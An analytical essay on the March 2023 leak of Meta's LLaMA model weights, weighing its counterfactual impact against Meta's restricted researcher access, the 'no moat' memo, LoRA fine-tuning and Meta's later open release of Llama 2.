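# How much difference the March 2023 LLaMA leak made, compared with Meta's restricted researcher access

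## The release, the leak and the comparison to be made

LLaMA is a family of four large language models, programs that learn from a huge body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, announced it on 24 February 2023 and offered the models only to researchers whose applications it approved. A week later someone posted a copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone with enough disk space could then download it. Developers then built hundreds of modified versions, along with tools for running the models on home computers. People still disagree about how much of this work depended on the leak, since some of the best-known projects came from people who could get the models directly from Meta.

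### What Meta offered

Meta published the code for running LLaMA and a paper on how it trained the models. It held back the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, also called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, give the four sizes as 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion, which Meta rounded to 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B. (The downloadable files label the third one 30B.) Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machine, alter it and pass it on, and the maker can't reliably detect or stop this. By contrast, OpenAI kept the weights of ChatGPT, then about three months old, and sent users only text, so it could refuse a request or close an account.

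LLaMA was also harder to use than ChatGPT because it was a base model, which only continues text. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who later helped spread the leaked copy, gave an example in an interview he posted online as shawwn (2023). Asking the model "What's the theory of relativity?" would not work well, so a user had to type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model finish the sentence. To make a base model answer questions, a developer has to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples.

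The weights mattered in large part because they let people start from a trained model and fine-tune it, which is cheap compared with the original training. Touvron and colleagues put the training of the 65B model at about 21 days on 2,048 A100 chips, the high-end Nvidia processors of the time, or roughly a million chip-hours. At the two dollars an hour that Presser quoted for an A100, the final run alone would have cost about $2 million, before salaries and failed attempts.

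The models were also good for their size. The natural comparison was with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, which outsiders could use only through OpenAI's service. Touvron and colleagues report GPT-3 scores on seven common-sense tests, and the 13B LLaMA did better on five of them, in one case by only 0.3 points. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 46.9% to GPT-3's 43.9%. These leads are small, and benchmark scores are often a poor guide to everyday usefulness. But the 13B LLaMA roughly matched a model more than ten times its size, and it could run on a single graphics processor (GPU). At two bytes per weight, it would fill 26 gigabytes of memory, compared with 350 for GPT-3. The developer Simon Willison highlighted the same two claims, the GPT-3 comparison and the single GPU, when he posted about the announcement in *Introducing LLaMA*.

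The open models that already existed were weaker. GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model from the volunteer-founded research group EleutherAI, scored 33.6% on the same exam, while the 7B LLaMA scored 35.1% and the 65B version 63.4%. Presser, who had helped to start EleutherAI, recalled that its members, most of them with unlimited free time, had needed several months just to organise their training data. For people outside the large laboratories, LLaMA was a better starting point than anything they could download or were likely to build soon.

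Meta's terms excluded most of those people. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) limited the models to non-commercial research and promised to grant access "on a case-by-case basis" to academic researchers, people affiliated with government, civil society and academic organisations, and industry research laboratories. Applicants filled in a Google form, and Meta sent those it approved a link for downloading the weights. The model card, a short document that accompanies a model, describes the licence as a "non-commercial bespoke license" and lists research on language models, including their biases and risks, as the primary use. Anyone could get the code for running the models from the software-sharing site GitHub, but it was useless without the weights. How strictly Meta vetted applicants matters for judging how likely a leak was.

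### The torrent and the mirror

Most accounts date the leak to Friday 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post slightly earlier, at about 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time. According to the magazine, a user called "llamanon" posted it in a long-running thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. The post linked to a torrent, a file that downloaders pass to one another in pieces over BitTorrent, so there is no central server for a company to shut down. The magazine mentions only the 7B and 65B models, but the copy that Presser matched against the torrent held all four sizes, 219 gigabytes in total.

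The same day, someone proposed adding the torrent's magnet link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, beside the link to Meta's application form. A magnet link is a short address that a BitTorrent program uses to find files. The proposal was a pull request, a suggested change that a project's owner may accept or ignore, and was titled "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". Another pull request on 4 March pointed to copies on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models.

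Presser started downloading the torrent like anyone else. It was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link to Meta's own servers, which Meta had sent to the person who leaked the weights. He used it to download the files at 220 megabytes a second and was experimenting with the model within about half an hour. He then announced the link publicly, and Meta shut it off within two hours.

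By Presser's account, this happened at around two in the morning. Within 90 minutes he had copied everything to a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare, which he chose because it charged nothing for outgoing data. With most providers, he said, sending files this large to so many people would have cost thousands of dollars. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views. He assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models through it, but he gave no download count.

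The mirror mainly made the weights quicker and simpler to download. In llama-dl, the GitHub repository where Presser kept his download script under the same shawwn handle, he reported fetching all four models in 98 minutes, compared with about six hours by torrent at the speeds of 4 March. He also defended himself there by arguing that the weights were already out and that "determined hackers can get it themselves anyway". If that is right, his mirror gave few people access they could not otherwise have had. It probably did, however, bring in people who would not have bothered with the torrent.

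Presser also worked on the quality of LLaMA's output. In the first days many users on Twitter reported that LLaMA wrote badly, and he blamed the default settings in Meta's code, which made word choice too random and did nothing to limit repetition. He changed them, and by his interview on 6 March he judged the output very close to GPT-3's. The next day he added a note to the llama-dl page pointing downloaders to the improved code. The fix was in public code, and an approved researcher with the weights could also have found it. The leak allowed more people to try the model at once, and one of them knew what was wrong.

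The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked weights with a copy that Meta had distributed and found that they matched.

### Meta's response

On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove the copies on its site, and Hugging Face complied. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, posted a notice in which Meta called a copy an "unauthorized distribution" of its property, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Delangue also warned users against uploading the weights.

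Two weeks later Meta (2023) sought to have Presser's script removed from GitHub. The copyright notice, dated 20 March and sent for Meta by the brand-protection firm OpSec Online, named llama-dl and asserted that all or most of its forks (copies made by other users) infringed in the same way. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. That number gives some idea of the spread by then, but a fork contains only the script and takes one click to make. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, a user who contests such a notice gets the content back after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues. Llama-dl was online again by 2024, possibly through this process.

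The takedowns removed the copies that were easiest to find, on sites where developers already worked. They did not affect the torrent, so people willing to look a little further could still download the weights.

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak publicly, and it would not discuss with The Verge whether the files were authentic or where they came from. Its statement to reporters acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between "responsibility and openness". According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, Meta would keep sharing the models with approved researchers, and Fortune (2023) likewise reported that it had no plans to give up its open research practices. The official channel therefore stayed open throughout, so from 3 March there were two ways to get the same weights, and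 a finished project does not necessarily show which one its maker used.

### Who leaked it

The best evidence about the leaker is the download link left inside the torrent. Presser believed Meta generated a separate link for each person it approved, and he inferred that the leaker was probably an outside applicant rather than a Meta employee. He said he would be "shocked" if Meta did not check its list and find the match. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files, which may well be the same link.

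This is good evidence that the weights came through the approval process rather than a break-in at Meta. It is weaker evidence of who leaked them, because an approved researcher could have passed the link to a friend or left it where someone else found it. Meta has not publicly named anyone. It is also unclear whether the leaker opened the pull request. 80 Level relayed a report from Amjad Masad, head of the software company Replit, that the same person did both, while other accounts treat the leak and the pull request separately.

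Who leaked the model matters less here than how it got out. If the copy came from one of many approved applicants, any of the others could have leaked it a week or a month later.

### Four worlds

To ask what the leak changed is to ask for its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. "Without it" can mean several things, and the answer depends heavily on which one a writer has in mind. Four histories are worth keeping apart:

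- The actual history, in which Meta releases LLaMA to approved researchers and the weights leak after a week.
- Held restriction. Meta makes the same release, and the weights stay with the people it approved. Those people still publish papers, code and training data, and outsiders can build on all of these, but outsiders cannot run LLaMA.
- Late leak. Meta makes the same release, nobody posts the weights on 3 March, and somebody does so some weeks or months afterwards.
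- No release, in which Meta keeps LLaMA to itself or never trains it, and outsiders make do with GPT-NeoX and whatever follows it.

Without the March leak, LLaMA might still have leaked later. *BloombergGPT* (2023), a paper on a language model for finance, counts LLaMA among the models that require an application and warns that selective access "isn't a guarantee that the model cannot be leaked". The paper came out in the month of the leak, so the warning may have been written with hindsight. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls the open release of weights irreversible, because the developer gives up exclusive control over what others do with them. The same is true of a leak, so a later one would have led to much the same outcome after a delay.

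A little notation helps. Take any outcome that one can count, such as the number of projects built on LLaMA by the end of July 2023, and let *A* be its value in the actual history, *H* under held restriction, *L* with a late leak and *N* with no release. The full gap between the actual history and no release then splits in two:

*A* − *N* = (*A* − *H*) + (*H* − *N*)

The first bracket is what the leak added to a restriction that would have held. The second is what Meta's restricted release achieved without any help from 4chan. If *p* is the probability that the weights would have leaked later anyway, the expected impact of the March leak is

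*A* − [(1 − *p*)*H* + *pL*]

Invented numbers show how much the answer depends on the comparison. Suppose there were actually 100 projects, and there would have been 60 if the restriction had held, 80 if the model had leaked later and 10 if Meta had released nothing. The release and the leak together then added 90 projects, and the leak added 40 compared with a restriction that held. If a later leak was as likely as not, the baseline is the average of 60 and 80, which is 70, and the leak added 30. Crediting the leak with all 90 would triple its estimated effect.

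The leak also differed from what an open release by Meta in February would have been, because it gave people the weights without permission to use them. Meta's licence still barred commercial use, and the takedowns showed it was prepared to enforce its rights, at least against redistribution. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called this "the worst place of all", with the model still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. His description of access is fair, whether or not one shares his worry. Ignoring the licence carried little risk for a hobbyist but probably more for a company with lawyers.

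### How accounts of LLaMA merge the worlds

Writing about LLaMA often describes the full gap, *A* − *N*, but attributes it to "the release" or "the leak" as though these were one event. A clear example is a June 2023 letter from two US senators to Meta's chief executive, reproduced in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). The senators date the danger from the appearance of the weights on BitTorrent, then list Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford University researchers built on LLaMA, among the signs of possible abuse. But university researchers were the first group Meta had named as eligible for access. Alpaca counts as an effect of the leak only if its makers relied on the leaked copy or would have acted differently without the leak, and the letter offers no evidence of either.

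Academic work often merges the events too, usually because it is asking a different question. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes the application process, the leak and Meta's openly downloadable Llama 2 of July 2023 in order, but then credits "these releases" collectively with the many variants that followed. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI laboratories should have to publish small versions of their models, treats the uptake of LLaMA since 2023 as a "natural experiment", pointing to about 15,800 citations of the first paper and more than 7.7 million downloads of the most popular variant. These totals extend through the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose weights Meta itself made widely available, so they are some evidence of the value of having such models at all but almost no evidence of what the March leak changed.

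The problem is subtler in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), which finds that language-model researchers contributed more to GitHub after LLaMA than before. It counts weeks from Meta's announcement and leaves out the first, 24 February to 2 March. The leak is usually dated to 3 March, so the omitted week was the only one in which researchers could have got LLaMA only from Meta. In every week of the "after" period, both the release and the leak could have affected contributions, so the estimate cannot separate their effects, however well it measures them combined.

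### Whether, when and how many

Even with the right baseline, "the leak mattered" can mean three different things. The leak may have determined whether something happened at all, such as a project nobody would ever have started without the leaked weights. It may have changed only when something happened. Or it may have let more people take part in work that approved researchers would have done anyway.

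Simple counts tend to blur the difference between projects that existed only because of the leak and projects that it brought forward. Suppose that by May 2023 there were 40 more LLaMA projects than there would have been if the restriction had held. Without the leak, those 40 might never have existed, or they might all have appeared by the autumn, once their makers had Llama 2 or another open model to build on. In the second case, the leak only brought them forward by a few months. A count taken in May would be the same in both cases, so one has to keep counting to see whether the gap closes, and also ask whether the leak itself affected Meta's decision to open up Llama 2.

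The number of participants can itself matter, because a large group will sometimes find what a small one misses, as happened with Meta's default settings. Approved users' work can also reach unapproved users. If a team with Meta's permission publishes a modification that works only with the original weights, the team did not need the leak, but most people who use the modification may have. Participation is the hardest of these effects to measure, because public records such as those on GitHub omit anyone who downloaded the weights from a source like Presser's mirror and tried them without publishing anything.

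## The main views of what the leak changed

Most people who wrote about the leak in 2023 were arguing about something else, such as Google's strategy or the risk of spam, and mentioned its effects only in passing. Some thought it changed little, because many people already had the weights and everyone else would soon have got them. Others thought it was decisive, because it gave access to people whom Meta's terms excluded. One can also argue that it mattered mainly because it showed companies what outside developers would do with a good model, which affected what they chose to release.

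### The case that it changed little

No named author seems to have defended this view in full, but several writers have supplied parts of it. Put together, the parts make this argument:

1. Meta had given the weights to thousands of outside researchers and was still taking applications.
2. The university teams behind the best-known early derivatives could get the weights that way.
3. With so many copies in circulation, somebody was bound to post one.
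4. People without a copy could use other open models, and better ones were coming.
5. So the leak only brought forward, by a short time, access that most people would have had anyway.

On the first premise, The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company and soon had more than 100,000 requests for access. Four thousand is a lot of people to trust with a file, but the number of requests weakens the argument. Requests outnumbered the original recipients by about 25 to one, so unless Meta later approved most of them, most people who wanted LLaMA did not have it. On the second premise, VentureBeat's *Meta and Google news adds fuel to the open-source AI fire* lists Stanford's Alpaca team among the researchers who got the weights from Meta.

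Many people have called the leak inevitable. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the attempt to keep the model restricted "felt a bit like Swiss cheese" (Goldman, 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*). In a June letter to Meta, two U.S. senators wrote that the weights had appeared on BitTorrent "regrettably, but predictably" (U.S. Senate, 2023). All of them were speaking after the leak, and none estimated how long the weights would otherwise have stayed private. The senators still thought the leak was important, and called it a significant increase in the sophistication of the models available to the public.

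If a leak was inevitable, the alternative to the March leak was a later leak, not a restriction that held. In that case, the March leak changed little only if the later one would have come soon.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state the fourth premise most clearly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they wrote that models "only slightly less capable" had been available for years, and gave GPT-J, an earlier EleutherAI model, as an example. But they were discussing scams and disinformation, for which mediocre writing may be good enough. They also described LLaMA as the most capable model then publicly available, so they can't be read as claiming that the leak made no difference to people who wanted to build a chatbot.

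Hardware limits also give the argument some support. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint" on using LLaMA, since most people did not own a machine that could run the largest version, the 65B model. If so, the leak gave most people very little. She was right about the 65B model, but within days of the leak people were running the smaller ones on laptops with a free program called llama.cpp.

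### Willison's analogy with Stable Diffusion

That program prompted one of the earliest arguments that something large had changed. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, published on 11 March, compared LLaMA with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released openly in August 2022. People could run Stable Diffusion on their own hardware, and developers could alter the model itself. Willison thought the resulting burst of invention was still going on, and that one add-on, ControlNet, had recently put Stable Diffusion ahead of its closed competitors.

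Willison argued that language models had lacked an equivalent because none of the dozens of open ones was at once easy to run on his own hardware, large enough to be useful (ideally as capable as GPT-3) and open enough to tinker with. LLaMA and llama.cpp together now met all three conditions. The program used quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, to shrink the 7B model to 4 gigabytes and the 13B model to just under 8. Willison ran the smaller model on his laptop on the evening of 10 March and the larger one the next morning. He had expected this to take a few more years.

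The three conditions are a better test than size alone. In the interview he posted as shawwn, Presser said he was excited because the largest public model so far had 20 billion parameters. He overlooked BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that an international group of researchers had released in 2022. But BLOOM was far too big for a home computer, so it failed Willison's first condition.

The leak matters to the analogy because LLaMA met the third condition, being open enough to tinker with, only because anyone could now get the files. Willison knew that Meta's terms were strict and that LLaMA was not really open, but he concluded that "the genie is out of the bottle". The comparison with Stable Diffusion is weakest here, because a company could not safely build a product on leaked weights. Willison recognised this and predicted that unless Meta relaxed the licence, LLaMA would end up as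 "more a proof-of-concept" than a model people kept using. He was therefore claiming that the leak had a large effect on what people believed was possible, but a much less certain effect on what they would be running a year later.

### The Google engineer's memo

The most widely discussed argument for the leak's importance comes from an internal Google memo that was also leaked. An anonymous person shared it on a public Discord server, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They said they had verified that it came from a Google researcher, and that they disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, later told The Verge that he thought the memo was real but also disagreed with its conclusions.

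A moat, in business, is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had one, because outside developers were improving small models faster and far more cheaply than the companies were improving large ones. The evidence was mostly a timeline. It opens with Meta's announcement and then the leak, under the heading "The Inevitable Happens", and continues with nine entries:

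| Date in the memo | Entry | Maker, where the engineer names one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | LLaMA runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny cheap computer | Artem Andreenko |
| 13 March | Alpaca, tuned to follow instructions; code for doing similar training on one gaming GPU | Stanford; Eric Wang |
| 18 March | LLaMA runs at a practical speed on a MacBook without a GPU | Georgi Gerganov |
| 19 March | Vicuna, a chatbot trained for $300 | Several universities |
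| 25 March | GPT4All, a model and a collection of others, trained for $100 | Nomic |
| 28 March | Cerebras-GPT, trained from scratch | Cerebras |
| 28 March | LLaMA-Adapter, which adds image input in an hour of training | |
| 3 April | Koala, a chatbot trained for $100 | Berkeley |
| 15 April | A chatbot and a public dataset of human preferences | Open Assistant |

At least two of the dates are wrong. Willison was already running Gerganov's program on a MacBook on 10 March, and Vicuna's makers dated their announcement 30 March. The second error affects the argument. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, describes a chart in the memo on which LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna score 68%, 76% and 92% of ChatGPT's mark, with GPT-4 as the judge. The engineer had labelled the gaps between them "2 weeks apart" and "1 week apart", which makes progress look as if it were speeding up. With the right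 dates, each gap is 17 days. That is still very fast, but the acceleration disappears. (The engineer also conceded that the method of scoring was suspect.)

The engineer argued that the leak mattered because it gave people access to the model. From 3 March "suddenly anyone is able to experiment", and individuals could ignore licence terms that a company had to follow, since they were unlikely to be prosecuted. The engineer expected properly open models to replace LLaMA eventually, but thought the leak meant hobbyists "don't have to wait" for them.

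But the engineer gave at least as much credit to a cheap method of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft had published in 2021. A model's weights are arranged in large grids, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA leaves *W* alone and learns two thin matrices, *B* (*d* by *r*) and *A* (*r* by *k*), whose product is added to it:

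*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

This requires learning *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and *r* = 8, that is about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a 256-fold reduction. The engineer put the reduction at up to several thousand-fold, and the cost of an update to a model of popular size at about $100. People could also build on one another's improvements by stacking these updates, and could share them without sharing Meta's weights.

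A LoRA update does nothing without the original weights, and without cheap fine-tuning, most hobbyists who had the weights could have run LLaMA but not improved it. If either had been missing, much of the hobbyists' part of the timeline would probably not have happened, so it is a mistake to ask what percentage each was responsible for. The leak could be necessary for that work without being the main reason it was possible.

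The engineer also conceded, in the entry for 28 March, that the community was "no longer dependent on LLaMA" because Cerebras had trained its models from scratch. Believers in the leak's importance tend to leave this out. The remark should probably not be taken literally, since the engineer described most open development in May as still building on Meta's design, so people evidently preferred LLaMA even when they had an alternative. Read literally, it would mean that the dependence had lasted 25 days.

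### How the argument for a decisive leak fits together

Combining Willison's essay and the memo with VentureBeat's report gives a fuller argument than any of them makes alone:

1. Before March 2023, no model that the public could download was at once useful, small enough for ordinary hardware and easy to modify.
2. Meta's terms excluded people without a research affiliation.
3. The leak removed that barrier overnight, and quantization and LoRA meant that newcomers needed little money.
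4. The newcomers did things that approved researchers would not have done, or would have done much later.
5. So the leak was decisive for the wave of work that followed.

VentureBeat stated the third premise without qualification, saying that the leak, rather than Meta's release, first gave developers around the world full access to a model of this class. This seems right about access, at least for developers who had no hope of approval.

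The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least support. The engineer wrote that many of the new ideas came from "ordinary people", but three of the nine entries after the leak list universities as the makers, and one is about a model that does not use LLaMA. Individuals appear mostly in the entries about running or training LLaMA on cheap hardware. Looser versions of the argument omit this premise. ephektikoi's *The LLama Effect* calls the leak a "significant catalyst" and then lists Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala among its results, though all three came from universities.

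Predictions also differed about who would use a leaked copy. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicted that bad actors would use it while conscientious researchers kept to Meta's rules. If most capable developers had kept to those rules, the leak would have added misuse and little else. The Google engineer, by contrast, assumed that individuals would happily disregard the licence for personal projects. The timeline gives some support to the engineer's view, but it doesn't record where each person got their copy.

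### The case that it worked through companies' later decisions

The evidence for an indirect effect comes mainly from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He told Goldman that he and other leaders were surprised by the demand for the leaked model. People wrote to him, to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and to chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth, urging them to make it openly available, and some thought it could create an entire industry. The messages led to weekly calls about whether to release the next version openly. Opponents asked how Meta could charge for something it had given away, and what would happen if somebody used the model for hacking. Zuckerberg decided in favour, and in July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially.

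As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Meta's leaders disagreed about openness at the start of 2023 and settled on restricted access.
2. The leak showed them a level of demand, and a supply of free improvements, that they would not otherwise have seen.
3. This led them to release Llama 2 openly, or to do so sooner.
4. Llama 2 and its successors reached far more people than the leaked files did.
5. So most of the leak's effect came through what Meta released afterwards.

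The best support for a change of mind is a statement that Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, made before the decision. In April 2023, a month after the leak, she told VentureBeat that many people would have liked LLaMA to be totally open, but added, "I don't think that's the responsible thing to do today." By the summer, according to Goldman, she was backing an open Llama 2. This shift over three months need not reflect a new view of the leak. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reported in June that Meta was concentrating on safety in the new model, which could by itself have made an open release seem more responsible.

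The Google engineer also saw benefits to Meta, calling it the "one clear winner" because developers everywhere were improving its design for free. Thomas Scialom, who led the later stages of training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, made a similar point on the podcast Latent Space in 2024. He recalled that people had called the early models too big, and that two weeks later one was running on a Raspberry Pi. He hoped the same would happen with Meta's new 405-billion-parameter model. His comments are fairly direct evidence that outsiders' work on LLaMA shaped expectations inside Meta, although he spoke of models that Meta had "published" and did not mention the leak.

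The main difficulty is that LeCun wanted openness long before the leak. According to The New York Times, he had always argued that making the code public would attract outside developers, who would improve Meta's technology faster. The researchers in Paris who built LLaMA wanted to release it openly, but Meta's legal and policy teams resisted. The dispute was therefore under way before the leak, and restricted access looks like a compromise that might not have lasted. Meta would also have learned about the demand from those 100,000 requests without any leak. But the official channel could not have shown as clearly what people would build when nobody had selected them.

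LeCun was also on the winning side of the dispute, and he gave his account more than a year later. He told much the same story at the VivaTech conference in 2026, where, according to the French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said he and Bosworth had argued vehemently for release. The debates clearly took place, but it is harder to say how far the leak decided them. The leak seems more likely to have strengthened an existing faction than to have created one.

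The leak could also have made companies less open. Biderman warned in The Verge that ignoring a good-faith attempt to share technology would "make it harder for people to release things". The senators' letter to Meta could have had a similar effect, since they asked what the company had changed about its sharing of models because of the leak. Meta still released Llama 2 openly six weeks after the letter, which counts against Biderman's prediction in Meta's case, but other laboratories may have quietly decided against sharing their weights. By 2026, the French Tech Journal reports, Meta had "clammed up" and Chinese laboratories led in open models.

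If the leak led Meta to release Llama 2, that weakens the case that the leak changed little. The argument that hobbyists would have had a good open model by July anyway relies on a release that might not have happened in July, or at all, without the leak.

### Different questions

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people measuring different things. VentureBeat reported that Stanford had the weights from Meta and that the leak gave developers worldwide access, which are compatible claims. If, for example, ten university laboratories would have published the same papers without the leak, but 50,000 hobbyists could run LLaMA only because of it, the leak would have had almost no effect on academic output but would account for nearly all of the users. Willison was writing about what a person could do on a laptop, so evidence that professors had access does not rebut him.

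LeCun's account concerns company policy, which a leak could change even if nobody outside Meta had produced anything of scientific value, as long as enough people asked for more. Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether harm would follow. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo asked who would control the technology. Their essay, *Open-Source LLMs*, describes a "playground for anyone with curiosity, coding skills, and a good laptop", and treats Meta's release and the leak as virtually one event. That is reasonable for their purpose, because a regulator faces the same problem however the weights got out, but it means the essay can't establish what the leak added.

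### Where the views part on the facts

Even with the questions separated, some disagreements remain that evidence could in principle resolve:

- How freely Meta approved applicants. If it accepted nearly anyone who filled in the form, the leak let in fewer new people, and a later leak was also more likely.
- Where the makers of the early projects got their weights, and whether those with permission relied on tools or improvements from people without it.
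- Whether outsiders did work that approved researchers would not soon have done themselves. The strongest candidates are the tools for running LLaMA on home computers.
- How long people without access would have waited for a later leak or a comparable open model, and whether Llama 2 would have been open in July regardless.
- Whether the number of people building on language models rose because of the leak, or was rising anyway after ChatGPT.
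- Whether anyone did serious harm with LLaMA that they could not have done with GPT-J or a commercial chatbot.

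## How selective Meta's access was, and whether a leak was likely

Meta probably sent the LLaMA weights to only a minority of applicants, but that still meant thousands of people, and its checks seem to have been fairly light.

### What happened to applicants

Meta introduced its application form, in *LLaMA is a model reserved for research*, by saying that it would review each applicant's "use case" and use their details only to decide whether they were eligible. The form also had a compulsory field for previous related publications. One applicant recalled, in an online discussion soon after the leak, entering "None" and still getting the weights very quickly. So Meta did not insist on publications. The story proves little else, because the applicant did not describe their other answers, and a university email address or a well-described project may have made up for the lack of publications.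 People are also more likely to post about an approval that surprised them than about one they expected.

Meta seems to have sent out its first large batch of download links on the evening of 1 March in California, five days after the announcement, judging by messages on LLaMA's GitHub page. On 27 February one user asked whether anyone had applied successfully, and on 1 March another, who had applied a couple of days before, was still asking. Early on 2 March, Universal Time, a user who had been approved could not get the download to work. Over the next 12 hours about a dozen others described errors in loading the models, on equipment ranging from gaming cards to data-centre chips.

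The suggestion to add the torrent to the same page came at 23:05 on 2 March, when it was already 3 March in much of Europe and Asia. If this reading is right, most of the first recipients had the weights for about a day before everyone else could get them, so the period of restricted access without a leak was much shorter than the week between the announcement and the torrent. A few people may have had the weights earlier and posted nothing.

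Refusals are harder to document. 80 Level reported that industry researchers and well-known AI enthusiasts had complained that Meta declined them for no apparent reason, but it gave no numbers. Some people who thought Meta had refused them may have just never received a reply. As late as January 2025, a researcher wrote on the GitHub page that they had applied for the first LLaMA two weeks earlier and heard nothing, and asked whether they had been rejected or put on a waiting list.

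The Guardian's *Will Meta’s massive leak democratise AI* (2023) mentions accusations that Meta favoured Western applicants, but does not say who made them or how many applicants Meta had rejected in each country. On 25 February, when few applicants, if any, had received an answer, a GitHub user objected that the rules would shut out independent researchers and people from countries without big institutions. Meta evidently did not exclude everyone outside the West, because a user who seems to have been in mainland China downloaded three of the four models on 2 March. When the fourth download failed the next day, the user suspected that Meta was blocking China. A preference for recognisable institutions could still have put applicants from poorer countries at a disadvantage. Checking this would require figures for applications and approvals by country, which Meta does not appear to have published.

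LeCun told the US Senate in September 2023 that Meta "vetted the people who could download the model", which it reserved for researchers and academics (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He was responding to a senator who had asked whether AI developers' safety teams could judge if releasing a system was a good idea. He did not explain what the vetting involved, and he did not mention the leak in that answer. If his account is accurate, Meta could still have approved people without publications, such as new doctoral students, or only glanced at each applicant's email address.

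The senators who had written to Meta in June took a harsher view, and when they released their letter, the Office of Senator Josh Hawley described Meta's vetting as apparently minimal. But in the letter, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, so the senators evidently did not know. Their judgement of the vetting probably rested mostly on the leak.

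### Requests and approvals

The best-known figure is from Meta (2023), which reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model when it announced Llama 2 on 18 July. The figure doesn't show how many people received the weights, because it counts requests rather than approvals. It also covers about 20 weeks, and only the first of them came before the leak. News of the leak may have prompted some of the requests. Some people probably applied more than once, as the researcher did in 2025, and others may already have had a leaked copy and wanted permission to use it.

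The total therefore doesn't show how many people were waiting for an answer on 3 March. If a large share of the requests came later, many people still asked Meta for files they could have downloaded without its permission.

The best available count of approvals is the 4,000 reported by The New York Times, which is about 4% of requests if Meta approved nobody after that count.

Meta had disclosed more about an earlier model, OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model offered to researchers in May 2022. By 26 July, it had received more than 4,500 requests and approved 668 "entities" in 49 countries, or about 15% of requests, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories (Meta, 2022). The comparison with LLaMA is rough, since one approved university may have many people with access.

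The chance of a leak depends on how many people have the files and how willing they are to share them, so a low approval rate does not make a leak unlikely. On these figures, Meta was more selective with LLaMA than with OPT-175B, yet it sent out about six times as many copies.

### How likely was a leak?

In the comparison of possible histories at the start, *p* stood for the chance that the weights would have leaked later if nobody had posted them in March. A simple model gives some idea of its size. Suppose that *n* people have the weights and that each has the same small chance *q* of leaking them, whatever the others do. Any one person keeps the weights private with probability 1 − *q*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

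*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With 2,000 recipients and a one in 1,000 chance for each, the probability that nobody leaks is 0.999 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about 14%. That leaves an 86% chance of a leak, even though 999 recipients in every 1,000 would have kept the files to themselves. The result depends heavily on *q*, which nobody knows:

| Recipients | *q* = 1 in 10,000 | *q* = 1 in 1,000 | *q* = 1 in 100 |
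|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 668 (approved for OPT-175B by July 2022) | 6% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 4,000 (reported for LLaMA) | 33% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Arvind Narayanan reasoned similarly, without the arithmetic. Answering a colleague's questions about the essay he wrote with Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he called the chance that at least one person would want to leak LLaMA "very high", because thousands had access and, from what he had read, internal controls were weak. As for motives, he guessed that many people in technology think it unjust for companies to hoard such models, and that many are also angry at being denied them. That anger explains the demand for a leak better than it explains the leaker's motives, because the leaker had probably been approved for access or had got the link from someone who had.

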